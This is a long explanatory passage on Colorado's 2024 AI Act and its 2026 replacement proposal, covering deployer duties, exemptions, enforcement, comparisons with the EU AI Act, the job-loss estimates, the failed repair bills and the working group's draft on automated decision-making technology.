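- the system's purpose, uses and benefits
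- foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them
- its inputs and outputs
- any data the deployer had used to customize it
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance and limitations
- what the deployer told people about it
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

An assessment done for another law could count if it was reasonably similar. The deployer also had to review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination, which was the closest the Act came to requiring a check of actual results. A lender could have compared a year of approvals across racial groups, but lenders often do not have data on race, and the Act did not specify an alternative.

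Most of a deployer's duties to individuals came in two stages. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, describe the system in plain language, state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, and give contact details. It also had to mention any right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law.

If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including how the system had contributed and to what degree, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger their life. Notices had to be accessible to people with disabilities and available in every language the deployer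 normally used with customers.

The Act did not define human review or require the reviewer to have any training. A manager who reread the same score and confirmed the refusal might have satisfied the Act.

A deployer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected. It had to notify the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The original bill had also required a report when discrimination was only "reasonably likely" to have occurred. Removing those words gave a cautious company a reason not to investigate a suspicious pattern closely, though ignoring one would have been hard to reconcile with the duty of care.

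The Act let the Attorney General demand a deployer's impact assessments and risk policy, but exempted them from public disclosure under Colorado's open-records law.

### Small deployers and other exemptions

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need a risk-management program, impact assessments, annual reviews or a website summary, if they met certain conditions. They could not use their own data to train the system, including for any continued learning, and they had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed. A letting agency with 12 employees that bought a standard tenant-screening score would have qualified, but it would have lost the exemption if it had trained the score on data about its own past tenants. Exempt deployers still had to use reasonable care, provide notices and explanations, allow corrections and appeals, and report discrimination.

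A small deployer also had to show people any equivalent impact assessment that the developer had completed and passed on. Oddly, this meant that a customer of a small company could have seen a full assessment while a customer of a large bank could not. But the Act required the developer only to provide the information for an assessment, not to complete one, so a product sold only to small businesses might never have been assessed.

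Other exemptions covered companies that already answered to another regulator. Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on algorithms in insurance counted as fully compliant. Banks and credit unions did too, but only if their regulators' guidance on high-risk AI was at least as strict as the Act and required them to audit their systems for discrimination and reduce it. The Act did not name any guidance that met this test. The Act also exempted systems that federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, and some federal contractors, except when the contractors used AI in decisions about jobs or housing. Connecticut's committee version had exempted only systems approved by the Food and Drug Administration. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

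One duty applied to AI systems of every risk level. A company that offered a system intended to interact with consumers had to make sure people knew it was AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

### Enforcement, penalties and the framework defense

Only the Attorney General could enforce the Act, and individuals could not sue under it. The Act set no fines of its own. It treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. A landlord that failed to notify 300 applicants could in theory have owed $6 million. Courts can impose much less than the maximum, and probably would have for a first paperwork mistake.

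A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. It had to have found the violation through feedback it encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It could follow the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one that the Attorney General designated.

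Following the NIST framework was therefore not enough for this defense. A lender with an excellent risk program could not have used the defense if a journalist, rather than the lender, had discovered the violation. This requirement gave companies a good reason to look for their own mistakes. The defense was also less generous than the cure period in the original bill, which would have let a company wait for the Attorney General to find the problem and then take 60 days to fix it.

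### How much came from the EU AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act, often described as a copy of the EU AI Act, resembled it much more closely in its first draft than in the law that passed. Rodriguez's original bill would have given developers of general-purpose models the same four basic duties as the EU does, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Its rules on marking AI-generated content closely tracked the EU text, including the requirement that technical solutions be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". It also had all four of the EU's exceptions for systems that do minor tasks. The developer duties and marking rules had come through Connecticut's bill, but the exceptions are not in Connecticut's committee version, so Colorado's drafters may have taken them directly from the EU.

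By the time Polis signed the bill, legislators had removed two of the four exceptions and the rules on general-purpose models and content marking. The Act kept the other two exceptions, the term "high-risk" and the duty to disclose chatbots. Its definition of an AI system also resembles the EU's, but both follow one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Council of the EU did not give the EU's law its final approval until 21 May 2024, four days after Polis signed.

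Much of the rest has American sources. The list of important decisions resembles the one in Colorado's 2021 privacy law, which already let people opt out of some profiling. The definition of discrimination depends on civil-rights law, the risk framework came from a US agency, and the penalties came from consumer protection law.

Colorado's law also differed from the EU's in that it had one heavily regulated class of systems and banned nothing. An employer could have used software to read the emotions of job candidates, which the EU forbids, as long as it met the duties for high-risk systems. Developers did not have to complete a formal conformity assessment, sign a declaration or register a product before selling it. The EU puts most of the duties on the provider, while Colorado put the impact assessment and the risk-management program on the deployer. That made some sense, because a deployer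 knows who its applicants are and how it uses a score. But hundreds of employers might each have assessed the same hiring tool, mostly by copying the developer's information.

The laws differ most in the harms they address. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to make them adequately accurate and secure, and to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado's duty of care covered only discrimination. If a hospital's software missed heart attacks equally often in patients of every race, sex and age, the hospital would have had to notify patients and complete an impact assessment, but would not have broken the duty of care.

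## Why Colorado reopened the law before it took effect

Governor Polis asked for changes to the 2024 Act on the day he signed it, 17 May 2024. He wrote to legislators that he was signing "with reservations", The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported. Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, objected to a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, and hoped the federal government would act instead. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* quotes his objection that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". The Attorney General's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

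Four weeks later, in an open letter that the State of Colorado (2024) published on 13 June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's own sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law before it took effect. They planned to:

- narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems, in line with federal and other states' definitions
- regulate developers rather than smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary third-party software
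- replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations by the Attorney General after the fact
- treat the consumer's right of appeal as a right to complain to the Attorney General
- consider other ways to attract technology companies, especially new ones

They explained that local businesses feared high costs, job losses and trouble raising capital. They also said they were open to delaying the law so it would match other states' rules.

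Moving to investigations after the fact would have been a large step away from the risk-based model. It would also have worked badly without notices, because people who don't know that software helped reject them are unlikely to complain. The 2026 Act kept notices and human review, although the three officials had wanted to cut them back. It also dropped impact assessments, which the officials had not mentioned.

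### The objections and the replies

The broadest complaint was that the law covered too much. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that lawmakers had effectively admitted the definition of AI was too wide by giving it a long list of exceptions. It also objected that the Act imposed extra duties on the use of software but did not address offline discrimination. For example, a landlord who rejected tenants on a hunch would not have had to provide the Act's notices or complete its assessments.

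Supporters could answer that the Act covered only software used in important decisions, and that one biased model can affect far more people than one biased landlord. Industry and public-interest groups agreed that the list of covered decisions needed clearer wording, but not on how to write it without leaving out uses that matter to consumers and workers.

Small organizations objected to the cost of complying. Adam Burrows, a Denver venture capitalist, called the Act's requirements "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens", and Roger Gose, a school technology director, said that small and medium-sized districts lacked the staff to comply. The Act already excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the most expensive duties, so the objection was stronger for a rural school district or a company of 60 people than for a corner shop. Business groups wanted a wider exemption.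 For consumer groups, the problem was that a faulty score harms a wrongly rejected tenant just as much when the landlord is small.

Developers said they could not control how customers used their products. In testimony against the bill, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that people could not always tell whether a discriminatory result came from the training data, the person who approved the decision, or something else. According to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, deployers such as small businesses, schools and hospitals feared penalties for bias that came from somebody else's software.

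Brianna Titone, who sponsored the Act in the House and worked with a coalition of its supporters, said that technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make". This is a little unfair to a developer whose customer ignores the instructions. But if nobody can tell afterwards where bias came from, that is a good reason to make both companies test for it beforehand, though a weaker reason to make one pay for the other's mistakes.

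Polis's objection about intent was the weakest of the four. US employment law has recognized disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and the 2024 Act covered only "unlawful" effects. An intent test also works badly for software. An employer can buy a biased résumé screener in good faith, and the developer may not have intended to discriminate either, so rejected applicants would have no one to hold responsible. In December 2025, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center defended state laws on civil-rights grounds, calling them essential to stop AI from "unleashing digital redlining", a reference to the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods.

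### Where the job estimates came from

Opponents of the Act often said that Colorado would lose 30,000 or 40,000 jobs because of it. Both figures come from a study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free enterprise. The institute published the study the day before a special session on the law. It used REMI, a commercial model that estimates how a change in costs or investment spreads through a regional economy, but the user has to supply the size of the change.

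The institute reached its figure of roughly 40,000 jobs lost in 2030 by assuming that the Act would raise production costs by 1% across finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. It called this assumption "highly conservative", but it had not measured any company's compliance costs. At that rate, a hospital group that spends $500 million a year would spend another $5 million every year because of the Act. That seems high for notices, assessments and appeals, at least after the first year.

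The lower figure, 30,359 jobs, is based on a study that found a 39.6% drop in the amount raised in an average EU venture capital deal after the GDPR took effect. The institute applied this drop to venture capital in Colorado and got 764 fewer jobs in 2030. It then assumed that the Act would also cut the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth by about 40%, which raised the loss about fortyfold. The GDPR study does not support that assumption, because a drop in deal size does not imply an equal drop in a sector's growth.

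The institute mostly left out effects on consumers, so its figures could not show whether the Act was worth its cost. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, nevertheless presented the 40,000 jobs as a projection. Crenshaw also called a 1% fall in productivity a projection, although the institute had borrowed it as an assumption from a study of Florida. The Chamber used that assumption to warn of up to 713,000 lost jobs nationwide. The Colorado Sun's opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) still used the 30,000 figure in June 2026.

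There was some evidence that the Act was hurting business. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said in August 2025 that companies were pausing expansions and reconsidering moves to Colorado. Critics also blamed the Act when Palantir, a data-analysis company, decided in February 2026 to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. None of this shows how many jobs Colorado lost because of the Act, but legislators had reason to take the complaints seriously.

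### The failed repair bill

The legislature first sought a compromise through the 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which Rodriguez chaired from August 2024 to January 2025. Its members agreed on only "a handful of relatively minor" changes, according to the task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025). They remained firmly divided on the duty of care, the meaning of "substantial factor", the small-business exemption, the right to appeal, and whether companies should get time to cure violations.

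Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have added exemptions, changed the rules on impact assessments and shifted some liability toward deployers, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025). None of the nine people who testified at its only hearing, on 5 May, supported it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists five witnesses from two business groups who opposed the bill, three who wanted amendments, and one from the labor federation AFL-CIO who was neutral. Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill his own bill, which it did, 5 votes to 2.

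Critics thought the bill still covered too many decisions, required monitoring that was not technically feasible, and made companies give intrusive notices, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery reported in *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. A lawyer named Stauss told IAPP, for *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, that the bill failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model's use after its release. Stauss expected civil-society groups to accept an easier duty of care and give up the right to appeal. If so, liability for harm had replaced the impact assessment and the appeal as the main obstacle.

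On the day the bill died, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Colorado Democrats asked legislators to delay the Act. Titone blocked a delay by filibustering in the session's final days, so the start date remained 1 February 2026.

### The special session and joint liability

In August 2025, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $783 million budget gap, and put the law on its agenda. On the first day, a committee rejected outright repeal 3 to 2. Rodriguez's bill, Senate Bill 25B-004, would have rewritten the Act around disclosure, including explanations of why an algorithm had counted against someone. More than 50 civil-society organizations supported this "AI Sunshine Act", according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. Many of the law's defenders were therefore willing to build it around disclosure months before the governor's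 working group existed, but in return they wanted companies to be liable for harm.

The dispute was over joint and several liability, under which each party responsible for a harm may have to pay for all of it. Suppose a landlord and the developer of a screening tool together owe $100,000 for discrimination, and the developer is 20% at fault. If liability follows fault, the developer pays $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer could have to pay the full $100,000 and then try to recover $80,000 from the landlord, bearing the loss if the landlord is bankrupt.

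This rule would help injured people because they would not have to work out which company caused the problem or worry that one of them could not pay. It would also give developers a reason to choose and supervise their customers carefully. But it could make a developer pay for misuse the developer had warned against. An earlier version of Rodriguez's bill contained safe harbors, which protected companies from liability in some circumstances, but an amendment late on Sunday, 24 August, removed them.

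Supporters thought they had a deal that night, but it collapsed on Monday morning. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the change would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system, as The Sum & Substance reported in *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez said business, consumer, labor and education groups had come together, but "big tech" had rejected the liability provision. He withdrew the provision too late to save the deal, then replaced the entire bill with one that only moved the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The Senate passed it 32 to 2, and Titone took her name off it. The legislature gave final approval on 26 August.

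In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon argued that the delay was not a victory for the industry, whose roughly 150 lobbyists had won a few months but no change to the law's content. That was true at the time. But he also predicted that wholesale changes would soon become practically impossible, and legislators replaced the whole law nine months later. The delay had given opponents another regular session in which to get it replaced.

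### The president's executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, writing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

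The 2024 Act did not require anyone to falsify anything. The president was presumably concerned that companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability, a concern the government later raised in the xAI case.

Trump gave instructions to several parts of the federal government:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws.
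- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make states on it ineligible for certain leftover federal broadband money. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) put the amount at stake nationally at about $21 billion.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforced such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
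- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

Trump also told White House advisers to draft a national law for Congress.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it must be an act of Congress or a rule issued by an agency under powers Congress gave it. A president's order only directs federal officials, and this one directed them to act "consistent with applicable law". The task force still had to persuade a judge that a state law was invalid. The broadband condition could make a law costly to keep, but a state could keep it anyway and challenge the condition in court. Faegre Drinker's *Executive Order Outlines a Future Federal AI Policy* (2025) advised that existing state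 laws remained in effect.

Colorado's leaders kept working on a new bill after Trump's AI order. Polis, who had earlier supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, was encouraged that Colorado could fix its law in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). Weiser objected to the funding threat but agreed that the law needed improvement. The order probably added urgency, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit, but the rewrite was already under way. When the order came out, Polis had been asking for a rewrite for 19 months, and the drafting group had been meeting for eight weeks.

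Narrowing the law did not satisfy the federal government either. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed the policy statement Trump had ordered, almost four months late. The agency wrote that Colorado's 2026 Act "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and might be preempted, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

### The governor's working group

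Polis convened the working group by letter on 13 October 2025, writing that "Colorado should not go it alone". Its 18 members came from three blocs: AI developers, companies and agencies that used AI, and labor and advocacy groups. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) noted that the format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed in August. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025) counted 19 members plus two nonvoting members, and reported that only five people had served on the earlier task force.

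Polis left legislators and lobbyists out of the group, but it still included Furman and Brittany Morris Saunders, who led the Colorado Technology Association and had testified against the 2025 repair bill. Other members included Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, Gose for the school districts, and Burrows. Burrows and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, carried proposals between the business and consumer sides. The group used a professional facilitator, as Furman had suggested a year before.

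The closed meetings probably made it easier for members to offer concessions that their supporters would have attacked. They also kept the public from seeing who had conceded what. Both sides had reasons to settle. Without a new law, the 2024 Act would apply to companies from 30 June. Consumer groups had already seen legislators postpone it once and could expect another attempt. Burrows said liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours.

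The "unanimous agreement" that Polis announced on 17 March 2026 was a shared preference for the draft as a starting point. The members had voted for it, but nearly all of them had also voted for "targeted revisions". Burrows was among the few who voted for the text as it stood. Coltrain and Klamann, who reported the vote in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, noted that one member's revisions might well anger another. The group had postponed its final vote several times, partly over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers, and members were still negotiating the night before the announcement.

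The members had also made no plan for getting the draft through the legislature, and Robinson called the process from there "clear as mud". Rodriguez, whose support the draft would almost certainly need, had not yet reviewed it.

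## The March 2026 proposal

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is a 13-page draft bill labeled "Version: KILO". It would have repealed the 2024 Act and replaced it with a shorter law covering decisions made from 1 January 2027. Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* reported that the bill senators introduced in May closely resembled the draft.

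### Which technology it covered

The working group's definition of ADMT covered "any technology that processes personal information and uses computation" to help make a decision about a person. The technology did not have to learn from data. Software that rejects every rental applicant whose income is below a minimum set by a manager probably fell outside the 2024 Act but would probably have counted as ADMT. *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech, described the draft's definitions as arguably broader than the old ones but noted that new exceptions narrowed them.

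Three kinds of technology were not ADMT:

- ordinary software such as web hosting, spam filters, spellcheckers and calculators, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning
- tools used solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review
- general chatbots, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid it

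The 2024 Act had a similar list, but the list stopped applying once a company used the technology in a consequential decision. The draft removed that condition. The 2024 Act would have covered a landlord who pasted rental applications into a general chatbot and asked it to pick a tenant. Under the draft, the landlord could have argued that the chatbot was not ADMT because its terms prohibited that use. The draft did not specify whose intention mattered, so a court might have rejected this argument on the grounds that the landlord "intended" the chatbot for the decision.

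The proposal would have covered a tenant-screening product built on a large language model such as ChatGPT and sold for that purpose. Some news reports, including Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026), were therefore too broad in describing such models as excluded.

### Which decisions it covered

The draft kept seven of the 2024 Act's eight areas, including jobs, housing and loans. Mayer Brown noted that it left out legal services. A legal-aid office could therefore have used software to choose its clients without telling them.

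A decision counted if it materially affected a person's access to one of these things, or if it set a different price or terms that were reasonably likely to restrict access. Software that made one tenant pay a deposit of three months' rent instead of one might have met this test, but a $5 difference in monthly rent almost certainly would not have.

The draft protected more people than the 2024 Act in one respect. The Act covered only Colorado residents, while the draft also covered anyone a company was evaluating for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a nurse in Texas applying for an apartment in Denver.

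The working group also exempted a long list of activities:

- low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling, classroom personalization and customer-service triage
- advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation
- summarizing or organizing information for a person, if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially affects the result
- narrow procedural tasks that involve no prediction about an individual
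- cybersecurity, spam filtering and fraud prevention, including identity checks and controls on money laundering
- routine academic administration

Most of these exemptions are reasonable, but the one for fraud prevention could have mattered a lot. If a benefits office's software wrongly flags an application as fraudulent and the office stops the payments, the family loses the money just as it would after any other refusal, but the office could have argued that it owed the family no disclosure.

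### The "materially influence" test

The new duties applied only to ADMT that materially influenced a consequential decision. To meet this test, the output had to be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision and also affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people, recommending a result or narrowing the choices. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses did not count.

Mayer Brown considered this a higher bar than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor", which only had to assist in a decision and be capable of altering it. Whether it was higher depends on what "affects the outcome" means. Suppose a lender's software scores an applicant below the usual pass mark and the loan officer refuses the loan, but would have refused it anyway because the applicant has no income. If an output affects the outcome only when the result would have been different without it, the score did not affect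 the refusal, and the applicant would have received no disclosure.

But the working group listed scoring and ranking as ways of affecting the outcome. On that reading, the lender was covered as soon as the officer gave the score real weight, and the new test was not much stricter than the old one. This reading is more workable, because nobody can be sure what the officer would have done without the score. The draft let the Attorney General clarify the point in rules, with presumptions and examples.

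The proposal would plainly have covered a tenant-screening product that scores each applicant and tells the landlord to refuse anyone below 60. It plainly would not have covered software that books apartment viewings, which is routine scheduling. A language model that turns each rental application into a short summary is a less clear case. If it only condenses what the applicant wrote, the exception for summarizing tools applies. If it adds the words "unstable income", it has arguably classified the applicant, and a landlord who reads 80 summaries in an evening may well refuse that person because of those words.

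### What developers had to provide

A developer had to give each deployer a general statement of the product's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knew them, and the product's known limitations and risks. It also had to provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and any information the deployer needed for its own notices. It could withhold trade secrets but had to tell the deployer it had done so.

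The 2024 Act had also required developers to describe how they evaluated a system, checked its data for bias and reduced foreseeable risks. The working group dropped these requirements.

Developers also had to notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time". An update was material if the developer knew, or should have known, that it was likely to change the product's results in a way relevant to its intended use. Retraining a tenant-screening model so that it scored applicants differently would have qualified, but an ordinary bug fix would not. These duties applied only when the developer had marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed the product for use in consequential decisions.

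Developers and deployers had to keep compliance records for at least three years. The draft gave version numbers and change logs as examples. It did not expressly require a landlord to keep applicants' scores, which an investigator would need to find a pattern of discrimination.

### What people would have been told

Before the decision, a deployer had to give a clear and conspicuous notice that it used covered ADMT for consequential decisions, and explain how to learn more. Governor Polis described this as an up-front notice when such technology is used in "life-altering decisions", according to The Gazette. But a deployer could satisfy the requirement with a public notice or a link near the point of interaction. A landlord could have put one sentence on the application page about its general use of such tools, without telling applicants whether it would use one on their own applications.

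If a covered ADMT contributed to an adverse outcome, the deployer had 30 calendar days to send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the product's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
- instructions for obtaining and correcting personal data
- instructions for requesting human review, "if available"

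This was less than the 2024 Act required in one important way, because that Act entitled people to the main reasons for an adverse decision. Under the draft, a landlord could have written: "We refused your application. Our screening software gave you a score of 41, and we relied on it together with your references." The applicant would have known what role the score played but not why it was 41. They could have asked what types of data went into it, but the draft did not require anyone to tell them which types lowered the score. The Attorney General had to adopt rules on these disclosures by the end of 2026, and those rules could have made the disclosures more informative.

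Thirty days is also a long time in some markets. A landlord may rent an apartment to someone else within two days, so an applicant who finds an error a month later has little to gain by challenging it.

A person could have the deployer correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions. Correction did not automatically lead to a new decision, so an applicant whose file contained somebody else's eviction would have had to get the record corrected and also request a review.

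The 2024 Act had not defined that review. The draft required the reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also had to have enough information to understand the system's limits and the "principal factors" behind the output. Oddly, the draft did not guarantee this information to the person who had been refused.

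The review was available only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Government Technology noted that because of this wording and the曖phrase "if available", people might not always get one. The 2024 Act had required human review where technically feasible, and some companies and schools had warned that appeals would take up most of their staff, The Sum & Substance reported. That concern is understandable for a university that rejects 20,000 applicants a year, but the draft did not define "commercially reasonable", so a landlord with six rejected applicants could also have argued that review was unreasonable.

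### Enforcement and the cure period

Only the Attorney General could have enforced the new duties. A violation would still have counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, but the Attorney General would first have had to notify the company in writing and give it 90 days to fix the problem. If the company fixed the problem and sent a statement describing the fix, the Attorney General could not have sought civil penalties for that violation, though a court could still have ordered the company to prevent future ones.

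Under the 2024 Act, a landlord that failed to notify 300 applicants could in theory have owed $6 million. Under the draft, the same landlord could have sent the notices after receiving the Attorney General's letter and paid nothing. The Attorney General could skip the cure period if a company had violated the law repeatedly, or if the office could show that the violation was knowing. A company that had never checked whether it was complying would usually have had 90 days to fix the violation.

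### Who pays for discrimination

A dispute over liability had ended the August 2025 negotiations. The working group resolved it mostly by relying on existing law. The draft created no new right to sue, but a person could still bring a discrimination claim under laws such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Neither use of an ADMT nor compliance with the new duties was a defense.

In such a case, the court would divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The draft did not create joint and several liability, but it preserved any that existing law allowed. Where no such liability applied, a tenant could not recover a bankrupt landlord's share of the damages from the developer.

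A developer could be liable only if the deployer had used the product in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and the product had materially influenced the decision. A company that sold a score for screening tenants would not have been liable if a customer used it to choose employees. This protection applied even if the developer had not supplied the required documentation. That seems too generous, because a customer can hardly be blamed for failing to follow instructions it never received.

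It is also unclear how often existing law applies to developers. Discrimination law is aimed mainly at the business that makes the decision. Under the draft, a developer "may be held liable for a violation of existing law", so a tenant would probably still have had to show that existing law applied to the developer.

The working group also restricted contracts between developers and deployers. Otherwise, a large developer could have avoided its share of liability by requiring every landlord who bought its product to cover the developer's losses. The draft voided promises to cover damages from a party's own part in a violation of Colorado discrimination law. A developer could still rely on such a promise if the customer had gone outside the intended use and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Companies could also buy insurance. The draft limited the enforceability only of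 terms covered by the ban, although The Sum & Substance reported that it did not limit the enforceability of contract terms.

The draft's ban on developers passing their share of damages to customers was one of its better ideas, because a developer that must pay its own share has more reason to look for bias before it sells a product. But that incentive depends on how likely someone is to sue and win, and a single rejected applicant rarely has evidence of a pattern.

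### What the draft removed

Law and the Workplace's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* (2026), written for employers, described the proposal as far narrower than the 2024 Act. The duties that would have disappeared were:

- reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination
- risk-management programs
- impact assessments and annual reviews
- reports of discrimination to the Attorney General, and developers' warnings to their other customers
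- public summaries of high-risk systems and how companies managed their risks
- telling people that they were interacting with an AI system

*Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (Marr, 2026) described the change as erasing detailed requirements for bias audits. That slightly overstates the 2024 Act's requirements, because the Act would have let deployers assess their own systems without having an independent auditor check the results.

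Sophie Baum, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, warned companies not to treat the end of the duty of care as permission to stop evaluating their systems. She argued in Law Week Colorado's *New draft poised to replace Colorado AI Act* that they would still have to understand a system to describe it accurately. Her argument is true up to a point. A landlord needs to know how its staff use a score to explain the score's role, but it can write that explanation without knowing whether the score disadvantages disabled applicants.

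### The assessments that other Colorado laws still require

The closest thing to the lost duties is in insurance law. Section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, bars insurers from using outside data such as credit scores, purchasing habits or court records, or models based on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Discrimination is unfair if a group's worse results go beyond what the insurance risk reasonably explains. For example, if a model charged Black drivers 15% more on average but their claims cost only 3% more, the insurer would probably be violating the law.

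The statute directs the state's insurance commissioner to adopt rules requiring insurers to test for this, manage the risk, and have an officer attest that they do both. Insurers' filings are confidential, and people who sue an insurer privately cannot use them as evidence.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force since 15 October 2025, so far applies only to individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. It does not cover home or renters' insurance. Insurers in the covered lines that use outside data must keep an inventory of their models, put the board or a board committee in charge of oversight, review their framework every year and file an annual report. They must use the framework to check for unfair discrimination by race, although the statute also covers other characteristics.

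The most important part is still missing even for the insurers that the regulation covers, because the Division has not adopted the quantitative standards they are supposed to use to test their models. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* addressed the problem for life insurers' reports due in December 2024. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that an amended version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests until the standards exist. The other duties still apply.

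The Colorado Privacy Act also requires companies to assess and document some profiling before they use it. Under *Data protection assessments* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, a company must do this when the profiling presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. The Code of Colorado Regulations applies the duty even when a person reviews the output or takes part in the processing. The requirement is fairly close to the impact assessment that the working group removed.

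However, it protects far fewer people. The Privacy Act's definition of a consumer excludes employees and job applicants. The Act generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling data. It also exempts banks and other financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. A large online rental marketplace might have to assess how it profiles its users, but an employer screening résumés, a bank scoring loan applicants and a landlord with 40 apartments would not. The draft would therefore have left no general state duty to assess hiring or bank lending systems for discrimination before using them.

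### Special treatment for insurers and hospitals

The draft largely exempted insurers and hospitals, even though insurance and health care were on its list of covered decisions.

The draft treated an insurer subject to section 10-3-1104.9 as complying with the new law in its insurance business. The 2024 Act had a similar provision. The approach makes sense for a car insurer, which must already run a risk framework and give customers useful information after an adverse decision. It makes much less sense for a renters' insurer, which is subject to that section but not yet to any rule on testing or risk management. The draft could have excused the renters' insurer from sending notices even though it did not yet have those other duties.

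The proposal would have let the insurance commissioner write rules on consumer notices, which might eventually have helped. But the drafters, presumably by mistake, numbered this power (3)(d), already the number of the clause that keeps insurers' filings confidential.

The health-care exemption covered organizations subject to the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, and their contractors. They only had to give patients a general notice, which could be part of their existing paperwork, that they used "advanced technologies including automated decisions systems". If a hospital used software to decide which patients got a specialist appointment, those it turned down would have had no right under the draft to an explanation or a review.

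Shook, Hardy & Bacon described this as an expansion of the 2024 Act's exemption, while Inside Global Tech called it a limit because organizations now had to give notice to qualify. In practice it was an expansion, because the old exemption covered only health-care recommendations that a provider had to act on and that were not high-risk.

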